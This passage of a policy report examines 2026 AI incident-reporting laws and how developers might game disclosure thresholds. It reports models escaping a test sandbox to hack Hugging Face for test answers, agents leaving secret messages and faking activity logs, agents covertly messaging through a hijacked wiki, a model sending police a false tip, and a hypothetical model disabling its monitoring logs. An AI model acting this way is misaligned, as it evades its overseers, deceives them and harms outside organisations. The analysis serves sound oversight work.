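The law's publication requirements worked in this case until an official had to act. Outsiders could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it said it had done. OpenAI already published both kinds of document before SB 53, so the law mainly added penalties for breaking a promise. Penalties help less when the promise is vague and the company that wrote it also gets to say what it means.

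A second complaint from the Midas Project may be easier to settle, because it is much simpler to determine whether a company has published a document than whether a model has long-range autonomy. In September the group alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its new Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

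### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between July 9 and July 13, an automated attacker carried out about 17,600 actions on the internet and got into some of the company's internal systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for California legislators. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on July 16. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company knew an AI agent was responsible but not which model powered it.

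Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own. It had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models got out of the isolated test environment and, without being told to attack a real company, broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the system meant to catch this kind of behaviour missed it. Staff came across it about two months later because of an unrelated outage. Reporting deadlines usually run from the day the company discovers an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can report late, or never, without breaking the law.

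### Why California did not require a report

On August 10 two committees of the California Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told them that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He did not go through the law's four categories of critical safety incident, but three of them are easy to rule out.

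The category for stolen or altered model weights doesn't apply, because nobody is known to have taken or changed OpenAI's weights and nobody was hurt. The category for harm from a catastrophic risk doesn't apply either, because the damage was far below the statute's threshold. OpenAI arguably lost control of its models for several days, but the law doesn't cover a loss of control that injures no one.

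The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied each condition to the incident soon after OpenAI's statement.

They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but public accounts did not show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. Stronger evidence of deception came in late August, when the evaluation group METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, which the developer relies on.

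The condition about tests is also arguably met, because the law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes the opposite view, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena argue that the incident caused little financial loss and no injury, far less than the mass harm the statute describes. Greater hacking ability raises the potential harm, but so do most improvements in AI. However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and these models did both. Someone could reasonably conclude that models able to break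 into an AI company unprompted might do much worse damage at a water utility.

The state's conclusion is defensible, but the question is closer than Snow suggested, especially after METR's report. The public discussion barely covered that question. The committee's background paper described the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out deception, the one category that might have applied. Cal OES doesn't seem to have changed its position since METR's report. A spokesperson said in a statement Mission Local published on September 9 that the law was never meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

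The deception category is also circular. A company often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or what the episode implies about catastrophic risk, until it has investigated. As Arnold and Llerena observe, incident reports are supposed to produce that information, yet the law requires a report only if the company already has it. The New York and Illinois laws, which are not yet in force, would raise the same problem.

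### What a report would have added

If OpenAI had filed a report, the state might not have learned much from it. The law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. OpenAI's public statement of July 21 already covered most of this. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that the full account OpenAI had promised to publish would probably be more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

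An earlier report could have been much more valuable. If the law had covered the irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May, a 15-day deadline would have expired by June 15, more than three weeks before the attack began. Officials could have asked what OpenAI was doing about the activity. They had no power to stop the tests, so asking might have achieved nothing, but they would have known about the problem before another company was attacked.

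The quarterly summaries on internal use might have given an early warning, since one from the spring could have mentioned the unreleased model. But the summaries are confidential, and Snow told the hearing only that his office "can receive" them. When Bauer-Kahan asked him whether any reports had come in through the state's portal, he said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents but gave no number, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

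He also said that everything the state knew about these incidents came from voluntary public disclosure. Cal OES had since briefed developers on their obligations under SB 53, but seven months after the law took effect it was still writing its procedures for responding to a serious report. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying. The Attorney General later announced an investigation of the break-in, and OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

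### Whether the EU required one

OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the break-in, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. Küsters sees this gap as structural, since developers run their most demanding tests before release. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

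Bastians and Herbosch (2026), however, argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report this incident, though the Act may not cover future ones. The facts partly support their conclusion. Küsters attributes the break-in to one unreleased model, but OpenAI named two, and a Politico article quoted in the Assembly committee's paper described one of them as publicly released. If that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market when it took part, the exemption for unreleased models doesn't easily cover it.

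That would be an unreliable basis for a reporting duty. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible. If that model had acted alone, the harm to Hugging Face would have been much the same, but the case for a mandatory report would have been weaker. The Commission also could not enforce a reporting duty in July, because it gained the power to investigate and impose fines only in August, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains.

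### The German wiki

In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or any regulator, discovered the activity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5. Reuters reported that its leadership had known for weeks by then.

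European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier later confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report, but he would not say when. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", and without the date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported promptly or only after the researchers had exposed the incident.

It is also unclear which duty the report was meant to satisfy. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm, but the agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown that they caused measurable harm. The code has no obvious deadline for reporting a model that acts in a way its developer never intended but causes no damage. California's law didn't cover the incident either.

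Even so, this is the closest thing to a success for mandatory incident reporting in 2026. A regulator with the power to demand corrective measures received a report. Regnier said the Commission expected such reports to be precise about the measures a company planned to take, and that it remained in close contact with OpenAI. But the report did not uncover the incident, and the public has not seen its contents.

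### Anthropic's two reviews

After OpenAI explained the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests for similar incidents. On July 30 it announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. An outside contractor had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, while Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access.

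At the August hearing, Anthropic's Kyla Guru said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with less powerful models but does not require it. A compute threshold makes sense for deciding which companies should write safety frameworks, but the damage a break-in does to its victim does not depend on whether the model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Guru suggested that legislators reconsider the threshold.

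On October 9, Anthropic published a second review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

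In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. Still, Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The false tip shows that SB 53's definition can leave out incidents an affected organisation would want to know about. The law covers deception only when a model deceives its own developer, so lying to the police about a murder doesn't qualify. The other categories don't apply because nobody was injured. If Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, the reporting duty would not have applied to it.

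### Who told the public

The table adds more of the year's incidents from ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). It leaves out the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute because that concerned a broken promise rather than an incident.

| Incident | Who made it public | Known report to an AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | EU AI Office |
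| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | Anthropic | None known |
| A Meta model hacks another company | Meta | None known |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies, May | Google, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal | None known |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, spring | Outside researchers | European Commission |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health statistics portal, June | Australia's prime minister, after a call with Altman | None known |
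| OpenAI agents use US government websites in unexpected ways | OpenAI, and the research lab Transluce | None known |
| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip, July | Anthropic | None known |

Some of these statements were more voluntary than others. OpenAI explained the Hugging Face break-in after the victim had announced it, and Google confirmed its incidents after a newspaper asked. OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own, though nobody had accused it of any. The companies also knew that legislators were considering stricter rules, which may have encouraged some of the disclosures that weren't required.

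Hugging Face's announcement led to OpenAI's public explanation, which led Anthropic to check its records. A confidential report from OpenAI to Cal OES would probably not have prompted that check, because other developers would not have seen it. A week after Anthropic's announcement, Meta disclosed an incident involving the same problem with the test environment. The same contractor, a startup called Irregular, had also run the Google tests.

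OpenAI made the most drastic change, also after a public statement. One day after disclosing its agents' activity on US government websites, it announced a pause in training its most advanced models. The timing doesn't prove that publicity caused the pause, since OpenAI's internal review may have prompted both the disclosure and the pause. But no other disclosure in the table was followed so quickly by a decision about training.

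The table can include only incidents that somebody revealed. When KQED reported on the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed a model escaping containment. Gemini had already hacked three companies by then without the public knowing, so Google's silence didn't mean it had better control of its models.

California's first anonymised summary of incident reports is due from January 2027. The law doesn't require the summary to include anything from the quarterly filings on internal use. If Cal OES applies its threshold as it did to the Hugging Face break-in, the summary may omit every incident in the table.

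## Who would use reports on AI training runs?

The quarterly summary of catastrophic risk from internal use is the most likely of California's confidential filings to contain an early warning. Whether that warning helps depends on who reads it. In a hypothetical summary sent to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in early October, a large developer reports that an unreleased model now writes much of the code for the company's next training run. In 6 of 2,000 internal tasks, the model switched off the logging that staff use to monitor it. The company has added a second monitor, considers the remaining risk low, and plans to start the run in November.

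A real summary might be much vaguer, because the law doesn't specify its contents. But someone who understood this one might want the company to find out, before starting the run, why the model switched off the logging.

### California's emergency office

Cal OES coordinates California's response to disasters. The summary arrives through a portal run by Cal OES's cybersecurity centre, so the first person to read it may know a lot about network intrusions but less about how training affects a model's behaviour.

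Few people would be available to use these reports. The California governor's budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to carry out SB 53, according to the state Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). These were proposals in March, and the final budget may differ.

If five developers filed every quarter, two people could keep up with the 20 summaries a year. It's harder to judge whether 6 cases in 2,000 are alarming. An official would need to know what the tasks were, whether anything in the instructions encouraged the model to switch off the logging, and how many cases the company might have missed.

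The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doesn't require anyone at the office to work this out, because the office's duty to review incident reports doesn't extend to the summaries. The office must restrict the summaries to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information", and the clause that lets officials pass incident reports to other parts of government doesn't mention them. An official could argue that the governor needs to know about the logging. A cautious lawyer would probably advise against sending the summary anywhere else.

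The official could still phone the company and ask questions, but the law gives the office no power to demand the full assessment or delay the run.

In July 2026 Arnold and Llerena argued that when such information stays in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting "without most of the benefit". Most of the work is in producing the information, and sending it to someone who can act on it takes little more. They find it confusing that some states restrict the sharing of internal-use summaries in particular, since tests of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information that matters to national security.

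The restriction exists because a summary could reveal a weakness that an attacker might exploit, and every extra reader makes a leak more likely. These risks are a good reason not to publish the whole summary, but a weak reason to keep it from a few federal officials who already handle military secrets.

### New York's new office

From January 2027 New York will receive much the same summary, and its officials will be freer to use it. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can share summaries with the state's Attorney General and other government agencies, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office can also write rules requiring developers to report more. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that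 financial regulators already use. An official in another state might therefore learn about the logging from New York but not from California, even though the company had told both.

On September 21, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the office, DIGIT, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Marc Gilman, its deputy director, is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company. Large developers must pay assessments that fund the state's oversight, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), so the office may be able to grow without competing for general tax revenue.

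The Attorney General's new AI unit, led by Cristy Phillips from the office's Economic Justice Division, was still hiring in mid-November. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will also help enforce laws on chatbots that talk to suicidal users and on intimate images made with AI. Lawyers can tell whether a company has filed what the law requires, but both offices will need people who have trained or tested large models to judge the logging problem, and AI companies want to hire them too.

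Other states would probably find this harder. 75% of state technology chiefs named insufficient staffing as a major challenge in a November survey that StateScoop cites. The survey was mostly about how states manage their own use of AI, so it is weak evidence of their ability to regulate developers.

New York's officials couldn't stop the November run either. A proposed successor to the state's law would let regulators scrutinise model development and potentially limit a company's computing resources, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Officials worried by a report would then have some power over the run itself.

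### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office, the regulator with the strongest powers, doesn't receive California's summary. Since August 2 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can evaluate a model before release and restrict the model's access to the European market, according to Stan (2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

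A regulator still has to know what to ask about. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. An EU official who had read the October summary could request the full assessment of the logging problem. Without the summary, the official might ask the developer only general questions and get general answers.

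The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030, according to the Czech site AI Founders, which expects enforcement to depend mostly on complaints for now (*EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026). The Commission also faces criticism in Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Still, 36 people is a respectable number for overseeing a handful of frontier developers, and far more than California proposed.

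The office's legal authority is less certain. The model in the example is unreleased, and the Commission treats internal use as covered only in some cases, so the developer could argue that the Act doesn't yet apply. Even if the developer lost, the dispute might last beyond November.

### The federal and British AI institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute both test advanced models. An expert there who had tested several companies' models could judge whether 6 cases in 2,000 were unusual, and might know how to find the cause. But California's law gives neither body a right to the summary, and a developer doesn't need their approval to start a run.

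Their advice could matter a great deal if it reached someone with power. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead whenever an AI model raises serious national security concerns, as they think it did with Anthropic's Mythos. They also see the British institute as a trusted source of expertise for American officials. A draft federal bill would authorise $100 million a year for the American centre, about 160 times what California's governor proposed for Cal OES. As of mid-November, nobody had formally introduced the bill.

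Earlier notice would help the institutes more than a summary sent a month before the run, and California's summary need not mention the November run. Belfield points out that if the institutes knew when training would end, they could reserve staff to test the finished model, which might shorten the wait for results. National cyber agencies could also help protect the computing cluster from spies and saboteurs during training.

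### What outsiders can learn from public documents

Watchdogs, academics and journalists have to rely on what developers publish, but they can do a lot with it. The Midas Project, for example, compared OpenAI's framework with its safety report. After OpenAI explained the Hugging Face break-in, outside experts quickly asked how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had received, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. Arnold and Llerena note that many of the questions came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors. The public may therefore include better-qualified readers than any state office can hire, but these readers can only ask about incidents they know of.

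The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a group led by Stanford researchers, is the most systematic review of published documents. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what it discloses about its main model, including the training data, the computing power and how people use the model. The 2025 edition covered 13 companies, and the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Only three of the companies regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters.

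Some of the fall may reflect changes in the indicators and the companies covered. The results came out just before SB 53 took effect, so they show what companies disclosed without it. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies were most secretive about, and California doesn't require either in its transparency reports. A journalist looking for the size of a particular run would often not have found it in the developer's own documents.

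A high score means that a company disclosed a lot. The company could still be unsafe, since a detailed and accurate description of poor safeguards could earn points. The index also focuses on released models, so the unreleased model in the example wouldn't appear in it. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's researchers, told CalMatters that SB 53's effectiveness would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and the resources they received.

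### What a filing for investors could add

The public might learn more about internal use from a securities filing, which is written for investors. Suppose the developer in the example states in a filing that its models write 90% of its code, and that each engineer contributes, on average, 45 times as much code a day as two years earlier.

An outsider could learn something about safety from these made-up figures. If an engineer used to contribute 100 lines of code a day and now contributes 4,500, reading each line for five seconds would take more than six hours. The engineers probably couldn't check the code as closely as before unless they had other software or other models do some of the checking.

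The figures wouldn't show how often the models' code contained something the company hadn't wanted, or how much of that code went into training new models. A good internal-use summary would cover both, but it would stay confidential unless the company chose to publish it. Without the summary, the public would know how heavily the company relied on its models for code, but not what the company had told the state about the risks.

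Companies have a reason to give investors figures like these, because the figures make them look productive. Securities law discourages a company from lying about the figures, but nothing similar would lead it to volunteer how many times a model switched off its logging. If the problem threatened the business, the company might have to warn investors, though a general warning about unpredictable models might be enough.

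### Investors, insurers and business customers

Even if investors learned about the logging, many would want the run to start on time, because other people would bear most of the damage from a catastrophe. A large shareholder could ask to speak to the chief executive, but probably too late to affect a decision due in November.

An insurer that covers the developer's liability has more reason to be careful, and it can ask for documents that no law makes public. It could demand the full assessment and refuse to renew the policy until the company explains the logging. But insurers limit what they will pay. If the limit is $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $5 trillion disaster, so it has little extra reason to guard against the disaster. The developer could also go without insurance.

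Business customers receive the transparency report when a model comes out. A large customer might use its contract to ask for more information, but mostly about the model it uses. In Europe, companies that build products on another company's model can complain to the AI Office if they think the model's documentation or cybersecurity is inadequate. Such a complaint could start an inquiry into a released model, but the customers in the example don't know that the unreleased model exists.

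### The developer's own staff, and its rivals

The developer's staff learn about the logging first, because some of them discovered it and others wrote the summary. They can read the full assessment, rerun the tasks and question the engineers. A senior manager can also postpone the run without asking a court or a regulator.

Cautious staff can cite SB 53. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company reviews risk assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and the company must follow its framework. A safety manager could argue that after the six cases, the company has to reconsider letting the model write training code. The law doesn't mention the decision to start another run, so this argument is strongest if the framework mentions it. Some employees could also take their concerns to the Attorney General.

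The managers who can stop the run are also under the most pressure to start it. They may have reserved tens of thousands of chips for November, and they know their competitors won't wait. Reading the summary doesn't reduce that pressure, although signing it might make them think harder about the risk.

Rival developers have the expertise to understand the problem and could look for the same fault in their own models. But they don't receive the summary and can't postpone another company's run. If they heard about a delay, they might try to get ahead.

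### Who could change the November decision?

The ranking below reflects each reader's power to get the run postponed and how likely they are to use it in time. It assumes that every reader learns about the logging in early October. The order is a judgement, especially in the middle.

| Rank | Reader | Receives this kind of summary? | Most useful step before November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer's managers and safety staff | They write it | Postpone the run |
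| 2 | EU AI Office | No | Demand the full assessment and access to the model |
| 3 | Federal government, advised by its AI centre or the British institute | No | Press the company to wait |
| 4 | Journalists, watchdogs and academics | No | Publish the problem |
| 5 | New York's office and Attorney General | From 2027 | Share it with other agencies |
| 6 | Cal OES | Yes | Ask the company questions |
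| 7 | Insurers, investors and business customers | No | Threaten to withdraw cover, money or business |
| 8 | Rival developers | No | Check their own models |

The federal government has no clear legal power to stop the run, but it ranks high because a developer that wants government contracts and goodwill would find it hard to ignore a call from a senior official. But an administration that opposes regulating AI might never make that call.

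Journalists and watchdogs rank above the state offices because OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models one day after a public disclosure in 2026, while no state official is publicly known to have changed a training decision. But publicity might not have caused that pause, and a journalist could easily need more than a month to confirm a story about logging.

Cal OES is the only outside reader that already receives the summary, yet it ranks sixth. The California Legislature could help with a small amendment adding internal-use summaries to the clause that lets officials share incident reports. Cal OES could then send the October summary to federal experts the day it arrived, even if none of its own staff could explain why the model had switched off the logging.

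## How do firms game the forms?

The developer in the hypothetical example could have left the 6 cases of switched-off logging out of its summary and written only that it considered the risk from internal use low. It would probably still have met its duty. Gaming like this satisfies the wording of a reporting rule but defeats its purpose. It is often legal, so legislators can sometimes prevent it with better drafting.

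Companies in other fields have gamed disclosure rules in five main ways. They have stayed just below the size at which a rule applies, misstated their figures, benefited from inflated grades, avoided cases that would make them look bad, and written disclosures too vague to be useful. AI developers could do all five, and some have already filed vague documents.

### Staying below the threshold

Several American securities rules apply only to companies above a certain size, and companies cluster just below the thresholds. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) studied thresholds of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million in "public float", the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. A 2002 law, for example, made companies with a float of at least $75 million pay an outside auditor to check their internal financial controls.

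Ewens and colleagues found that when a limit applied at $75 million, the number of companies dropped sharply just above that size. They found no such drop in years when the limit did not apply, or at sizes that had no legal significance. If companies ignored these limits, their numbers would not change suddenly at $75 million.

Regulators measure float at the end of the second financial quarter, so companies know when it needs to be low. Those just below the limits had more debt and had paid out more to shareholders, which lowers the value of the shares without shrinking the business. They were also more likely to release bad news in the second quarter, but not in the third. Their investment hardly changed. The journal version, *Regulatory costs of being public* (2024), estimates that compliance costs companies near the limits 1.2% to 1.8% of their market value.

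Thresholds can also make published data misleading. Most Massachusetts factories that report toxic releases must include a chemical only if they use more than 10,000 pounds of it a year. If a factory uses 10,500 pounds one year and 9,500 the next, its reported releases of that chemical fall to zero, though its real releases may have hardly changed. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that such reporting gaps could account for up to 40% of the fall in reported toxic releases in the state, and could put factories in the wrong quarter of a pollution ranking up to 45% of the time. The 40% is a worst case, which assumes that factories released as much of a chemical after they stopped reporting it as before. Some factories may also have fallen below the threshold by chance.

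For the American AI laws, the line is 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a developer's original training run uses 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 4% below the 10^26 threshold. If the developer then spends 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26. All three state laws count reinforcement learning, so they would cover this model. A law that counted only the original run would exempt it and give developers a reason to move work into later stages.

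The state laws still leave some room for argument because their definitions don't mention the model's attempts at its tasks during reinforcement learning, although the natural reading includes them. If those attempts take 80% of the computation in reinforcement learning, a developer that counts only the adjustments to the weights adds 2 × 10^24 operations instead of 10^25. Its total is then 9.8 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

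The largest developers probably won't try to keep their best models under the threshold. Ewens and colleagues assume that only companies just above a limit will try to get below it, because a company far above would have to distort its finances too much. A developer whose best model takes five times the threshold likewise can't avoid the law without giving up the model. Avoidance is more likely among smaller developers and with less important models. A transparency report costs very little compared with a run of this size, so developers would more likely avoid the law out of secrecy or fear of lawsuits than to save money. The state laws' other test, revenue of $500 million, is harder to avoid because revenue is harder to manipulate than float and the laws include affiliates' revenue.

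Legislators could reduce the incentive to drop below the reporting threshold by requiring companies to keep reporting once they have started. A factory would report a chemical until it stopped using it altogether, and a developer that had trained one model above 10^26 FLOP would publish reports on all its later models, whatever their size. Officials would then receive more reports on models that endanger nobody.

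### What to count

A compute threshold also needs rules on which computation counts. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles. The most important is to count all the computation a developer uses on a project, including discarded versions of the model, data preparation, and the training of any "teacher". A teacher is a stronger model whose answers are used to train another model, a method called distillation.

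Their example of the problem involves money rather than FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. But that figure left out the cost of training R1, a more powerful DeepSeek model that V3 had partly learned from.

The state laws seem to have the same gap. A developer could train a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, keep it inside the company, and sell a smaller model that learned from it and took only 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The laws would cover the developer, which would have to give the states a summary of any assessment of the risks from using the teacher internally. But read literally, they would not require a transparency report on the smaller model, the only one that customers could use.

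Two of the principles exempt some computation from the count. Developers would not count the computation used to produce models and data that others have released freely, because they often can't find out how much was used and anyone can use those resources anyway. The exemption might exclude anything the developer itself had released in, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a developer could release a half-trained model and continue training it without counting the earlier computation. Developers could also leave out computation used only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the rule doesn't discourage this work.

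The other four principles concern how developers report and how legislators set thresholds. Developers may use reasonable estimates, but must file an itemised account that an auditor can check. Legislators should set a separate threshold for cost, because a developer can use less computation by paying people to write training data. Officials should revise the thresholds and counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

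These rules can greatly change the compute total. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model also spent 2 × 10^25 FLOP on versions it discarded and 3 × 10^25 on generating training data, the full count would be 1.56 × 10^26, more than 60% above the figure for the original run.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had recommended a narrower count that leaves out discarded versions and repeated computation. The narrower count is easier to produce and describes a single model, but the broader one is harder to game. Both proposals come from parties with an interest in the outcome. The Forum represents large developers. Schreier was employed by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules and funded the other two researchers.

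Full accounting would take staff time and give officials a detailed picture of a company's research methods, which could leak. It also can't settle every case, because a company may use one piece of basic research in five models, and much of the training that makes a model safer also makes it more useful. A developer near the threshold would have a reason to label as much of its work as possible "safety".

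### Abilities that the count misses

Even a perfect count of compute covers only training. A model that reasons for longer before it answers can solve harder problems with the same weights. Software that lets it run code, search the web or divide a job among several copies of itself can improve its performance further. None of this increases its training compute, so the law would exempt a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and cover one trained with 2 × 10^26, even though the first might be better at hacking, and so more dangerous, if it had hours to work on a problem and the second answered at once.

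Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, anticipated this problem in January 2025. Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order both relied on the assumption that larger pretraining runs would remain the main source of new abilities. By then, several leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large runs and were turning to models that reason at length. Some researchers thought good training data was running out, though Caputo acknowledged that others disagreed.

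This argument holds even if pretraining still improves models. If a growing share of a model's ability comes from other sources, the threshold will miss a larger number of capable models, and officials will find it harder to predict from a planned run what the finished model can do. More companies may also reach the frontier without the enormous clusters that make them easy to find. State laws that count reinforcement learning address part of this problem, but they don't cover abilities that come from longer reasoning or better software after training.

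Caputo suggests that regulators also monitor data, advances in algorithms and the computing power that models use after training. A law could also let officials designate a model because of what it can do, as the European Commission can. But the regulator would then need people who can test models, and a developer might not know whether the law covered a model until after training it. The best arrangement is probably to require advance notice of runs above a compute threshold and let the regulator add models that turn out to be dangerous.

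### Misstating the number

A company may accept that a disclosure rule applies to it and still file the wrong figures. This is sometimes fraud, but many disclosure rules allow estimates, so a company can choose a flattering method without technically lying. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that factories reported to the Toxics Release Inventory with readings from EPA monitors. The large falls that factories reported did not always appear in the monitor readings.

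The two researchers also tested the reports with Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large. The share of numbers that start with the digit d is approximately:

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

In many real datasets, about 30% of the numbers start with 1, and fewer than 5% start with 9. For example, a quantity that grows by the same percentage each year has to double to get from 1,000 to 2,000 but grow by only 11% to get from 9,000 to 10,000, so its first digit is 1 for much longer than it is 9. People who guess or invent numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern.

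The reports for lead and nitric acid didn't fit the expected pattern, so Marchi and Hamilton concluded that factories were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. The test can't show whether the factories lied, guessed or rounded. Errors can also make a company look worse than it is. A ProPublica reporter looked into apparently dangerous air pollution in Portland and found that the data were false.

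A developer can get a convenient FLOP figure in a similar way. Suppose it uses 30,000 chips for 100 days, and each can do at most 10^15 operations a second. If the chips average 40% of that speed, the total is about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. At 38%, it is 9.85 × 10^25, and the law no longer applies. Few outsiders could tell which percentage was right, and none of the state laws requires the developer to publish its calculation. A digit test wouldn't help, because it needs hundreds of numbers and only a handful of companies do runs this large.

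More specific rules seem to improve accuracy. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahran, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) found that factories' figures became significantly more accurate after the EPA changed its rules on lead in 2001. This surprised the researchers, because the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had apparently fallen. They suggest that the rule's detailed requirements made companies invest in better reporting, and that growing public concern about lead may also have helped.

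An AI law could require developers to calculate FLOP in two ways, from the size of the model and its data and from records of chip use, and to explain any large difference. But a detailed method can go out of date quickly. For example, chips can do more operations per second when they use less precise numbers, so a rule written for one generation of chips may give odd results for the next.

### Inflating the grade

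A simple grade creates a strong incentive to just reach the cutoff. San Diego's restaurants needed 90 points out of 100 for an A. Ho found that 703 of them had scored exactly 90 in their latest inspection and only two had scored 89. Of 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B and none had a C, so diners learned almost nothing from seeing an A in the window.

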